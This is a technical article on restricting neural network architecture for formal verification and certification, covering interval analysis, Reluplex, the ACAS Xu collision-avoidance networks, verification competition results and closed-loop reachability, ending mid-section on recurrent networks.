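# Restricting neural network architecture so that safety can be verified and certified

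## Feed-forward networks, loops, and what it means to verify a network

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers. Its behaviour depends mostly on constants, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Programmers don't write the rules the finished network follows, so reviewers can't check those rules by reading them. This is a problem in aircraft, medical devices and other systems where engineers must show, before anyone relies on a component, that it will not do certain things. Verification means trying to prove a precise statement about what a network does. Certification is an authority's decision to accept a system for a given use, and these proofs can be part of the evidence for that decision.

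The difficulty of verifying a neural network depends a good deal on its architecture, meaning the pattern in which its operations connect. Some safety analyses therefore cover only certain architectures, usually feed-forward networks with frozen weights. These networks handle each input in a single pass, keep nothing from one input to the next, and stop learning before they enter service. The restriction rules out memory and continued learning, which are useful, so judging whether it is worthwhile requires knowing what it makes easier.

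### Networks as graphs

A computation graph describes a network's architecture as a diagram whose nodes are operations and whose arrows show which result feeds which operation. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts with a small example that computes max(0, 2x + 1). The first operation takes an input x and computes 2x + 1. It is affine, meaning that it multiplies its inputs by constants and adds a constant. The output node then applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Practical networks stack these two operations in layers, sometimes with millions of weights.

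A feed-forward network has a computation graph with no cycles, so following the arrows never leads back to a node already passed. Mathematicians call such a graph a directed acyclic graph. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report intended to inform the US aviation regulator, defines the feed-forward network in these terms, with information flowing in one direction from the input layer, through any hidden layers, to the output layer.

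A network without cycles defines an ordinary function, which takes one list of numbers and returns another. In Albarghouthi's formalization, the value of a node is the node's operation applied to the values of the nodes that feed it. Those values depend on earlier nodes in turn, and because the graph has no cycles, this chain of dependence must end at the inputs.

Feed-forward networks can be large and modern. Image classifiers with 138 million weights have acyclic graphs, and so do vision transformers, which process images using the design behind today's language models.

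### Memory, feedback and learning in service

People say that a network "has a loop" when they mean quite different things, and the differences matter for what anyone can prove.

A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next. The simplest case is a running total, which adds each new input to a stored number and outputs the result. If it receives 0.1 twice, it outputs 0.1 and then 0.2. Diagrams show such a network with an arrow from a node back to itself. Albarghouthi treats this loop as shorthand for an infinite family of acyclic graphs, one for each possible input length. For a sentence of n words, the software lays out n copies of the loop's body in a row.

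In a closed loop, the feedback runs through the outside world. A controller steers a vehicle, the vehicle moves, and its new position becomes the controller's next input. The network itself may have no memory. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, call this a neural feedback system. In their model, the change in state at each time step depends on the system's own dynamics, the controller's output and an outside disturbance. Safety then means that every trajectory reaches a goal region without entering an unsafe region on the way.

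Open-loop verification, which examines the network in isolation, can succeed on a system that is unsafe. Suppose a vehicle's controller receives the signed distance e from a target and outputs a correction of −2.5e. It is easy to prove that the correction always points towards the target. But the new distance is e − 2.5e = −1.5e, so the vehicle overshoots by more each time. An error that starts at 0.1 exceeds 1 after six steps. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, makes the general point that open-loop tools cannot establish that a control system stays safe over time.

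The remaining complication is adaptive networks, whose weights change in service. Agogino and colleagues restrict their main recommendations to what they call static models, whose weights and architecture don't change after training; "frozen" means the same. Developers can still improve on a frozen model by collecting data in service, training a new model offline and replacing the old one. An adaptive network can have a graph without cycles, and a recurrent network can have memory even if its weights are frozen. "Feed-forward" and "frozen" are therefore separate conditions, and a safety analysis needs both.

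### Properties, and why tests do not settle them

A verifier tries to prove or refute a property, which is a precise statement about a network's inputs and outputs. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines a property by a precondition on the input and a postcondition that the output must satisfy whenever the input satisfies the precondition. A robustness property might require that any image whose pixels all lie within 0.1 of those in a given photograph gets the same label as the photograph. A property for a robot might require that the controller never outputs "right" when there is an obstacle on the right. An input that satisfies the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition is a counterexample, and one is enough to refute the property.

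Properties of this kind always describe only part of correct behaviour. Nobody can mathematically define what counts as recognising a cat correctly, so nobody can prove that a network does it. Albarghouthi argues that writing good specifications is harder than verifying them, and specification does seem to be the weaker step, because a proof covers only the properties someone thought to write down, over the inputs they thought to include.

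Why not simply test? Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and three further nodes:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- y = h1 + h2

At most one of h1 and h2 is above zero at a time, and y is the distance between the two inputs. The property "y is at most 0.99" fails only in two small corners of the square of possible inputs, near (1, 0) and (0, 1). Together they cover one ten-thousandth of the area, so a thousand tests at random points will miss both corners about 90% of the time. Testing every point is also impractical. A computer using 32-bit numbers can represent about a billion values between 0 and 1, which makes about 10^18 pairs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 36 years. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of inputs, so testing every combination would take far longer.

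Tests provide evidence about typical behaviour, and certification will still need them. Agogino and colleagues note that nobody can completely sample a potentially infinite input space, so engineers can only estimate from data how well a model performs on new inputs. Such an estimate is statistical, whereas a property is a claim about every input.

Two standards apply to programs that attempt the stronger claim. A sound verifier never declares a false property proved. A complete verifier, given enough time, settles every property. Either is easy to achieve without the other. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but incomplete. If a program instead searches for counterexamples and answers "proved" whenever it finds none, it settles every property but can declare a false one proved. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen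 and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition of a yearly competition for verifiers, in which one such search tool, SobolBox, took part. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and optimisation, and its entry describes its "holds" answers as high-confidence but unsound.

A verifier used in a safety case must be sound, because an unsound one can put a false statement into the evidence. Incompleteness is more tolerable because it only leaves some questions unanswered.

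### One network, worked through

The cheapest sound method replaces each number in the computation with an interval that must contain it. The rules are short. For an affine operation, add up the smallest possible contributions and then the largest, remembering that a negative coefficient swaps the two ends of an interval. For a ReLU, apply it to each end. Here is the property "y is at most 1" on the network above, layer by layer:

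- x1 and x2 each lie in [0, 1].
- x1 − x2 lies in [−1, 1], and so does x2 − x1.
- h1 lies in [0, 1], and so does h2.
- y lies in [0, 2].

This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, once for the lower bounds and once for the upper. The analysis covers every point of the square, and its answer is sound because y never leaves [0, 2], but it does not prove the property. For y to reach 2, h1 and h2 would both have to equal 1, which would require x1 − x2 to be 1 and −1 at once. Interval analysis misses this because it tracks the range of each node but not the relation between nodes. Albarghouthi gives an even simpler example: a network that computes x + (−x) always outputs 0, but interval analysis for x in [0, 1] gives [−1, 1].

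Splitting the inputs into two cases gives a tighter bound than the intervals did. If x1 is at least x2, then h2 is 0 and h1 = x1 − x2, which is at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x2 is larger, the same argument works with the indices swapped. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds. The bound is also exact, because the input (1, 0) gives y = 1.

An analyst can split the inputs instead of the ReLUs. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes input splitting and ReLU splitting as the two common strategies. Here, the analyst can cut the square of inputs into four quarters and run plain intervals on each. If both inputs lie in the same half of their range, x1 − x2 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so h1 and h2 are each at most 0.5. If they lie in different halves, one of the ReLUs is always 0. The bound on y is therefore at most 1 in all four quarters.

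A loose interval can sometimes be tightened without a split by using linear relaxation, which keeps formulas as bounds instead of bare numbers. If the input z of a ReLU ranges from −1 to 1, its output is never more than (z + 1)/2, the straight line joining the ends of the ReLU's graph over that range. So h1 is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and h2 is at most (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. When these bounds are added, the inputs cancel, so y is at most 1.

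The trick stops working for a slightly different output, m = x2 + h1. This is the larger of the two inputs, so it never exceeds 1, but intervals give a bound of 2. The linear formula gives (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1. Splitting gives the exact answer, since m is x1 in one case and x2 in the other. A different network design would not avoid the problem. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that no finite ReLU network computes the maximum of two numbers in a form that relaxations of one neuron at a time can bound exactly. Plain intervals are even more limited. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that there are sets of three points on a line that no ReLU network can classify in a way that interval analysis fully confirms.

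Exact answers therefore need case splits in general. Each ReLU whose input can take either sign may double the number of cases, so the work grows exponentially in the worst case. Leading verifiers reduce this work with branch and bound. They compute quick bounds first, split only where the bounds fail to decide the property, and repeat on the pieces. *Fast and Complete* (2020) points out that splitting alone does not guarantee completeness, because the verifier must also check which combinations of cases can occur. In the small network, the combination "both ReLUs on" contains only points where x1 = x2 and y = 0. A tool that bounds the two ReLUs separately and skips this check will keep reporting an upper bound of 2 on y there, even though no ReLU is left to split.

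These methods now work well on networks of moderate size. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the winning tool in the regular track of the 2026 competition, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems within the time limits. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

However, eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Some of these failures pose little danger; for example, a late bug in how one tool output counterexamples contributed to its 955 entries. But the count may be too low, because the organisers do not generally know the right answers in advance, and a false proof is discovered mainly when another tool finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tested for such errors using networks with hidden counterexamples that standard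 attacks miss, and found bugs in three well-established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN. A verifier's implementation can have bugs even when its algorithm has been proved sound.

Nearly all of this progress concerns acyclic graphs. The competition's overview of its benchmark networks lists fully connected, convolutional, residual and transformer designs. It lists no recurrent networks, although several of the tools can accept them.

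### What an acyclic graph gives, and what each loop takes away

**A fixed number of operations.** Each node in a feed-forward network runs once per input, so an engineer can count the operations before running the network and use the count to help set a limit on running time. In a recurrent network, which keeps internal state, the count grows with the length of the input, but for the ordinary kind it is known once the length is known. If a loop stops only when a computed value crosses a threshold, knowing the input's length is no longer enough to determine the count. A closed loop adds more decisions without changing the number of operations in each. Learning in service does not lengthen the pass from input to output, but the updates require extra computation that engineers have to allow for.

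Internal state and changing weights both stop a network's output from depending on the present input alone. With internal state, the network that keeps a running total gives different outputs for the same input of 0.1. With changing weights, the output also depends on what the network has learned since deployment. A closed loop does not have this effect, since the controller that outputs −2.5e always gives the same correction for the same e. The loop changes which values of e occur, because they now depend on earlier corrections, and this makes it harder to say in advance which inputs a property should cover.

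If a network's output depends only on its input, a tester can rerun a failed case and get the same failure. With a recurrent network, the tester must also restore the internal state. With an adaptive network, whose weights change during use, the tester must restore the exact weights. When a feed-forward network is part of a closed loop, tests of the network alone are still repeatable, but repeating a trial of the whole system requires returning the environment to its starting state.

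Even a frozen feed-forward network may not always give the same output for the same input, because computers round numbers and the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In standard double precision, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 comes to 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 comes to 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from run to run. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such features of the machine and change their behaviour in response, and these misled every verifier they tested. The verifiers had bounded the outputs of an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds. These networks were designed to mislead, and ordinary rounding errors are usually tiny, but they can still invalidate a proof that holds by a narrow margin. An acyclic graph does not fix the order of additions inside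 a node, so the hardware and software have to do that.

Interval analysis of the small network worked because each node's bounds came from nodes whose bounds were already known. The procedure still works after weights change in service, but the earlier result applies only to the old weights. Suppose an update raises the weight on h2 from 1 to 1.1, so that y = h1 + 1.1·h2. The input (0, 1) now gives y = 1.1, which exceeds the upper bound of 1 proved for the original network.

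Bounding internal state is circular, because the analyst needs a bound on the state before a step to bound the state after it. If each input to the running total is between 0 and 1, the total is at most 10 after ten steps and at most 1,000 after a thousand. The analyst can bound the total for any fixed number of steps, but no single bound holds for all steps.

A closed loop raises the same difficulty even when the network inside it is feed-forward and frozen. Akinwande and colleagues unroll a fixed number of time steps into one acyclic graph, with a copy of the controller and of the system's dynamics at each step, so that methods for feed-forward networks apply to the whole. The result is useful only if the bounds passed through the graph stay tight. For example, a gentler controller that outputs −0.5e halves the error e at every step. Interval analysis treats e and the correction as unrelated,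 so it widens the range by half at each step instead of halving it. If e starts between −1 and 1, after ten steps the analysis allows errors as large as 57, when the true error is below 0.001. Akinwande and colleagues reduce this excess by tracking how quantities at different time steps relate, which can be enough over a fixed number of steps. According to *Vancomycert*, tools that push sets of possible states forward step by step cannot provide a guarantee with no time limit, because the approximation errors compound.

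## Collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, alone and in closed loop

One of the most popular test cases in neural network verification comes from ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its networks are small, feed-forward and frozen, so verifiers can analyse each one well. But the networks operate in a closed loop, where every turn changes the geometry of the encounter and therefore the inputs they receive one second later.

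### From one table to 45 networks

ACAS X is the US Federal Aviation Administration's planned successor to TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that all large commercial aircraft must carry. Its ACAS Xa version advises pilots to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, adds left and right turns. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that a wrong advisory could steer the aircraft carrying the system (the ownship) towards the one it must avoid (the intruder).

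The designers computed the advice in advance. They modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities, and they scored every advisory in every situation. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the resulting lookup table takes over 2 gigabytes, which is a concern for certified avionics hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to approximate the table. An early prototype used 45 networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes.

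Seven quantities describe an encounter. Five are inputs to a network: the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading relative to the ownship, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The other two, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the system's previous advisory, determine which network runs. The designers reduced the time to nine values between 0 and 100 seconds, and there are five possible advisories, so there are 45 networks, one for each combination.

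Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, 300 in total, and about 13,000 weights. It outputs five scores, one per advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (carry on), weak left and weak right (turn at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (turn at 3 degrees per second).

The last advisory is a form of memory, since the system's current advice depends on it. A recurrent network would store this memory internally. Here, ordinary software stores the advisory and uses it to choose the next network, so each network's output depends only on its five input numbers. The designers split the system into several networks to get answers faster than a single larger network could give them. The split also helps verification, because a proof about one network doesn't have to account for internal state. However, an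 analysis of a whole flight still has to track the switches from one network to another.

The compression also loses information, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) notes, so a network can disagree with the table it replaced. That work describes a proposed hybrid remedy, called a safety net, that saves memory while guaranteeing that the compressed data stay correct. Without such a remedy, evidence about the table does not carry over to the networks, so someone has to check the networks themselves.

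### How Reluplex works

Before Reluplex, dedicated verifiers could handle only very small networks, for instance with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Katz and colleagues built on the simplex method, a standard procedure that either finds values satisfying a set of linear equations and inequalities or shows that none exist. Every part of a verification problem except the ReLUs already has this form. The network's weighted sums are linear equations, and the limits on its inputs are inequalities. Reluplex also adds the opposite of the property as an inequality, because it searches for a violation.

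Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for the number going in and one for the number coming out, and at first lets the two disagree. It then repairs disagreements one at a time. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with one input x, two hidden nodes h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x), and an output y = h1 + h2. They ask whether any x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. The search goes like this:

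1. Every variable starts at 0. That is too low for y, so Reluplex raises y to 0.5.
2. Now y no longer equals h1 + h2, so Reluplex raises h1 to 0.5.
3. The number going into the first ReLU is still 0, which doesn't match an output of 0.5. Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
4. That number should equal x, so x becomes 0.5 as well.
5. The number going into the second ReLU should equal −x, so it becomes −0.5. The ReLU turns this into 0, which is the value h2 already has.

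All the constraints now hold, so x = 0.5 is a solution. Reluplex found it without splitting any ReLU into separate on and off cases.

Repairs don't always succeed, because fixing one ReLU can break another. Reluplex counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits it into two cases only when the count reaches five. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the simplex method can handle it. A case is ruled out if its constraints contradict each other, and the property holds if every case is ruled out. This is called lazy splitting, whereas eager splitting divides every ReLU at the start, which gives 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90, for 300 ReLUs.

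Two further techniques reduce the number of cases. As it searches, Reluplex derives tighter bounds on the variables, which can show that a ReLU must be on or off. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often settled the rest. When a contradiction stems from a much earlier split, Reluplex returns directly to that split instead of revisiting the later ones.

### Why undecided ReLUs set the cost

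A ReLU is undecided if the verifier's bounds on its input allow both positive and negative values. A decided ReLU adds almost no computation, because it either copies its input or outputs 0. If all 300 are decided over some region of inputs, the whole network is a single linear formula there, and the simplex method can check the property in one run. Each undecided ReLU doubles the number of cases, so the computation a proof needs depends less on the total number of ReLUs than on how many stay undecided over the region.

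An experiment with Reluplex shows how widening the input region affects proof time. Katz and colleagues took one ACAS Xu network and five arbitrary input points, and tested whether the advisory could change if each input moved by up to a given amount. For one of the points, they proved that the advisory could not change for any of the amounts they tried. The proof took 6 seconds when the inputs could move by 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 seconds at 0.05, and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) at 0.1. The network and its 300 ReLUs were the same each time, so the proof probably took longer because a wider region leaves more ReLUs undecided.

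A designer can even make a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. Suppose the input z to a ReLU always lies between 1 and 3, so the ReLU is decided and outputs z. Replacing it with 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) still gives z, but uses two ReLUs that are both undecided. The tool Relusplitter generates test problems by replacing decided ReLUs with undecided ones in this general way. In the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues used a set of 120 problems on such networks and some of their originals, drawn from ACAS Xu and three image benchmarks. The verifier PyRAT settled 78% of them, compared with every problem in the ordinary ACAS Xu set. The image networks account for some of that gap, so it doesn't precisely measure the effect of the added undecided ReLUs.

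Probably no algorithm can avoid the doubling for every network. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that no method is fast on every case.

The easy part of the proof shows that anyone given a violating input can check it quickly by running the network. The harder part shows how to turn 3-SAT, a problem known to be NP-complete, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause names three conditions, such as "a is true", "b is false" and "c is true", and at least one of them must hold. The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every clause.

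To build the network, write 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not x" is then 1 − x. For a clause with conditions q1, q2 and q3, compute

1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3).

This is 0 if none of the conditions holds and 1 if one, two or three of them do. The ReLU stops the result from rising above 1. The final step adds up the results for all n clauses. The total can equal n exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

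The remaining gap is that a network's inputs can be fractions. Katz and colleagues add an extra piece of network to rule these out, but as printed it doesn't work, because at x = 0.5 it outputs 0, which is inside the range they allow. A simple fix is to require x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) to equal 0. As x goes from 0 to 1, this expression rises from 0 to 0.5 and then falls back to 0, so x must be exactly 0 or 1.

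NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it is weak evidence of how hard it is to verify the networks engineers train. Even networks built from 3-SAT problems aren't always hard to verify. The 2026 competition included 100 of them, with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved them all.

### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, allowing four hours per question. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. The best of the other solvers answered three, two answered two each, and two answered none.

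Reluplex was then used to check ten properties that matter for the system's purpose. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when an intruder is far away and much slower than the ownship. Reluplex proved this property for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours in total, an average of 2.7 hours each. Each proof needed about 37,000 case splits on average, far fewer than the 2^300 possible cases.

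A second property requires that a network never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested, in just under eight hours in total.

The network violated another property, which requires it to output either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" if the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left". After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network gave a different advisory, contrary to the lookup table. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy of this kind, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

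One of the violations pointed to a problem with the property rather than the networks. Katz and colleagues also required that "clear of conflict" never score worst when the intruder is distant and slow. It did score worst for some inputs in 35 of the 36 networks tested, but they decided this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory.

Katz and colleagues acknowledge that Reluplex does not guarantee that these proofs are sound. It uses floating-point arithmetic and monitors the accumulated rounding error, but that error could still make a proof wrong.

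### Where verifiers stand now

The verification competition VNN-COMP still includes the ACAS Xu properties. It applies the first four to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 problems, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. In 2026 three tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT) settled all of them, proving 139 and refuting 47. One of these problems, on which Reluplex timed out in 2017, is to check that one of the networks never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. PyRAT proved each of the first 45 problems in the competition's list of run times in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds. The improvement since 2017 comes partly from better algorithms and partly from hardware, since the leading tools now run on graphics processors.

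The competition has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 edition had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 sets. The table gives results from 2026 for α,β-CROWN, the overall winner.

| Problem set | Type of network | Parameters | Inputs | Problems settled |
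|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | fully connected | 13 thousand | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| VGGNet16 | convolutional | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet | residual | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | residual | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| ViT | vision transformer | 68 to 76 thousand | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN handled the largest network in the table without difficulty but failed on more than a third of the problems for the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. This is partly because the problems differed. Some of the VGGNet16 problems let only a single pixel vary, which should fix most of the network's ReLUs as active or inactive. For the two CIFAR-100 networks and the vision transformers, the designers of the problem sets removed problems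 that a quick bound could solve. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of the vision transformer problems. This result calls for caution because the designers had removed nearly all the problems with counterexamples that a standard attack could find, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten results on other sets that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

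Verification tools also still fail on some deliberately hard problems. A benchmark introduced in 2026 used image classifiers trained to be robust, and mixed moderately difficult problems with ones that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. The best tool settled 38 of the 60 problems.

Small networks may matter first in aviation. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk from the aerospace company Collins, lists ACAS Xu among the functions with a simple operating domain, for which engineers might be able to demonstrate that no unintended behaviour exists. Such a network has a few well-defined numerical inputs, each with a minimum and a maximum. Cofer expects vision networks to remain a challenge wherever the rules demand the highest assurance.

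The same talk reports that analysts used Marabou, a later verifier from the group behind Reluplex, to check a different collision-avoidance network, from Boeing. They confirmed that the ownship always turns away when the two aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. They also found that it fails to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which was unintended.

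### Why one safe answer at a time is not enough

All the properties so far concern a single run of a network. They can all hold in an unsafe system, just as the proof about the controller held even though the controller overshoots its target.

A controller could satisfy the property that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is dead ahead and closing, yet still fly the ownship almost straight at the intruder. It could do this by alternating between a strong left turn for one second and a strong right turn for the next. Every command is a turn, so the property holds, but the ownship stays within 3 degrees of its original heading. Ruling this out requires a statement about the sequence of commands and the resulting motion.

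The usual tool for verifying the closed loop is the reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in after a given number of steps. A state consists of the positions, headings and speeds of both aircraft, the vertical timing and the last advisory. To compute the set for the next second, an analyst bounds the network's scores over the current set and finds which advisories the network could issue. The analyst then computes every state those advisories could lead to one second later. If none of the sets contains a collision, the system is safe for that many steps.

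In practice the tool has to approximate each set with a simple shape, and the resulting errors compound, as they did for the controller that halves its error. In an aircraft encounter, turning is enough to cause this. Suppose the intruder's position relative to the ownship lies somewhere in a square 100 feet on a side, and the ownship is turning at 3 degrees per second. The square then rotates at the same rate as seen from the ownship. If each second the tool draws a new upright box around the rotated previous one, the box grows by about 5% per second. After a minute it is almost 2,000 feet wide, although the true set is still a square 100 feet on a side.

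The network also adds errors. If the tool's set of possible states is too large, some of those states may produce an advisory that the network would never give in reality. The tool has to follow that advisory too, along with every advisory that might come after it. With five possible advisories each second, there are nearly 10 million sequences after ten seconds. If the set grows to include a collision, the tool can't determine whether that collision could actually happen.

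Splitting the starting states into small cells reduces these errors but takes a lot of computation. An earlier study used this approach to prove the safety of a similar but simpler system called Horizontal CAS, whose networks have half as many neurons per layer. Even with the speed of each aircraft fixed at a single value, the proof needed 74 million cells and 227 hours of processor time.

### Working backwards from the collision

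Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions to check whether any encounter could lead to one, rather than following every possible encounter forwards.

The assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed. The ownship also keeps a constant speed, has perfect sensors and obeys each advisory at once. A real system would have to cope with much more, but it should at least be safe under these conditions. A collision here means a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. An encounter begins when the intruder comes within 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles), the system's range.

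Bak and Tran also changed the system slightly, by rounding the positions, speeds and headings before they reach the network. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so there is no need to bound the network's output over a region. It is enough to run the network on each rounded input. They divided the collision states into 1,267,200 cells and did the following for each one:

1. Take the command that was in force during the last second and undo one second of flight under it. For a fixed command the equations of motion are linear, so this gives the exact set of earlier states, without the growing boxes of the forward method.
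2. Consider each of the five advisories that might have come before that command, since each selects a different network. Run that network on every rounded state in the set, and keep only the states where it really does give the command.
3. If any of the remaining states lies beyond the system's range, there is a path from the start of an encounter to a collision. If not, repeat the process from the remaining states.

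If no states remain, no state leads to that cell. If this is true of every cell, the rounded system is safe. Otherwise, Bak and Tran replay the collision on the original system, without rounding. If the original system avoids it, they make the rounding finer and try again. They prove that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original one.

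It found collisions in the original system, usually within a minute. In one, the ownship is slow and the intruder fast, and the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but too late. A longer range might fix that. In a more worrying case, the intruder is approaching from behind, and the ownship is already moving out of its way when the system turns the ownship back into its path. In a third, which lasts 159 seconds, the command flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, and the angle giving its direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the input is the cause.

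Bak and Tran tested whether ordinary simulation would have found these cases by running batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the networks. A batch contained about 17 collisions on average when both aircraft were at the same altitude. When they started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so most batches would have found none. In 150 million simulations with different starting altitudes, no collision involved an ownship faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 964. Evaluators also often use simulation to compare the number of collisions with and without the system. This comparison can hide the worst failures, because a system can reduce the total while causing some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

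Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system is safe in one part of the operating range, where the ownship flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes. It covers only the system with rounding, so an aircraft would have to fly with the rounding in place for the proof to apply. It also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at these speeds can close by up to 2,400 feet in a second, so they could pass through the danger zone, which is 1,000 feet across, between checks. Bak and Tran say the method could cover continuous time by enlarging the sets. Neither limit affects the collisions they found, because those occur in the original system at the moments checked.

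On the fixed speeds from the Horizontal CAS study, the backward method finished in about a minute on a machine with 128 virtual processors. That is at most about two hours of processor time, compared with 227 hours for the forward method. However, the forward study did not depend on rounding the state, and its approach can also account for sensor errors and slow pilots.

The method only runs the networks, so it works for any size and any type of layer. Bak and Tran suggest that this could make it attractive for certification, since a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table. But the number of rounded states must stay manageable. It does for ACAS Xu because two positions, two speeds, a heading and a few discrete values describe everything that matters. A recurrent network would add its internal state, often hundreds of numbers, which would create far too many rounded states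 to check. The method therefore doesn't require a feed-forward network in principle, but it is much more practical for networks without hidden memory.

### Properties that do add up

The head-on property doesn't cover where a turn leads. A better-chosen property can cover a whole flight even though it concerns one decision at a time. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses such a property for vertical collision avoidance. It starts from an earlier proof, about the physics alone, which established a set of manoeuvres that keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. Showing that the network always chooses from that set then guarantees safety with no time limit. This requires no step-by-step simulation of the flight, in which errors would build up. The hard part is finding the safe set, which takes a separate mathematical proof for each kind of system.

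Researchers can also train a network, called a safety certificate, to label states as safe or unsafe. The verifier must check that every state labelled safe satisfies the safety requirement, and that one step of the system from any such state leads to another state labelled safe. If both hold, a system that starts in a state labelled safe stays safe. The 2026 VNN-COMP included 12 problems of this type, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each combines the controller, the dynamics and the certificate into a single feed-forward graph, so ordinary verifiers can handle it. Three tools settled all 12, confirming six certificates and refuting six. Another 80 problems tested a stability guarantee for a simulated drone, and two tools settled all of them. These problems approximate the drone's dynamics with a small network, so the proofs apply to the real equations only as far as the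 approximation is accurate.

Closed-loop verification has its own yearly competition, held as part of the ARCH workshop. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2025 edition, in which five tools tackled 12 benchmarks, a smaller field than VNN-COMP had that year. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the next one, and its example component is still a feed-forward network used as a feedback controller.

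## Recurrent networks: unrolling and invariants

ACAS Xu only has to remember the previous advisory, which ordinary software stores outside the networks. A recurrent network stores its memory internally, as a list of numbers called the hidden state. A proof about the network's outputs has to cover every hidden state it could reach, and those states depend on every possible sequence of earlier inputs. If the network runs without a time limit, these sequences can be of any length.

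### What no algorithm can decide

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* that idealised recurrent networks can carry out any computation that a computer can. Their networks have a fixed number of units, and the weights are rational numbers. At every step, each unit takes a weighted sum of the units' previous values, adds a constant, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. A network of 1,058 such units can run any program.

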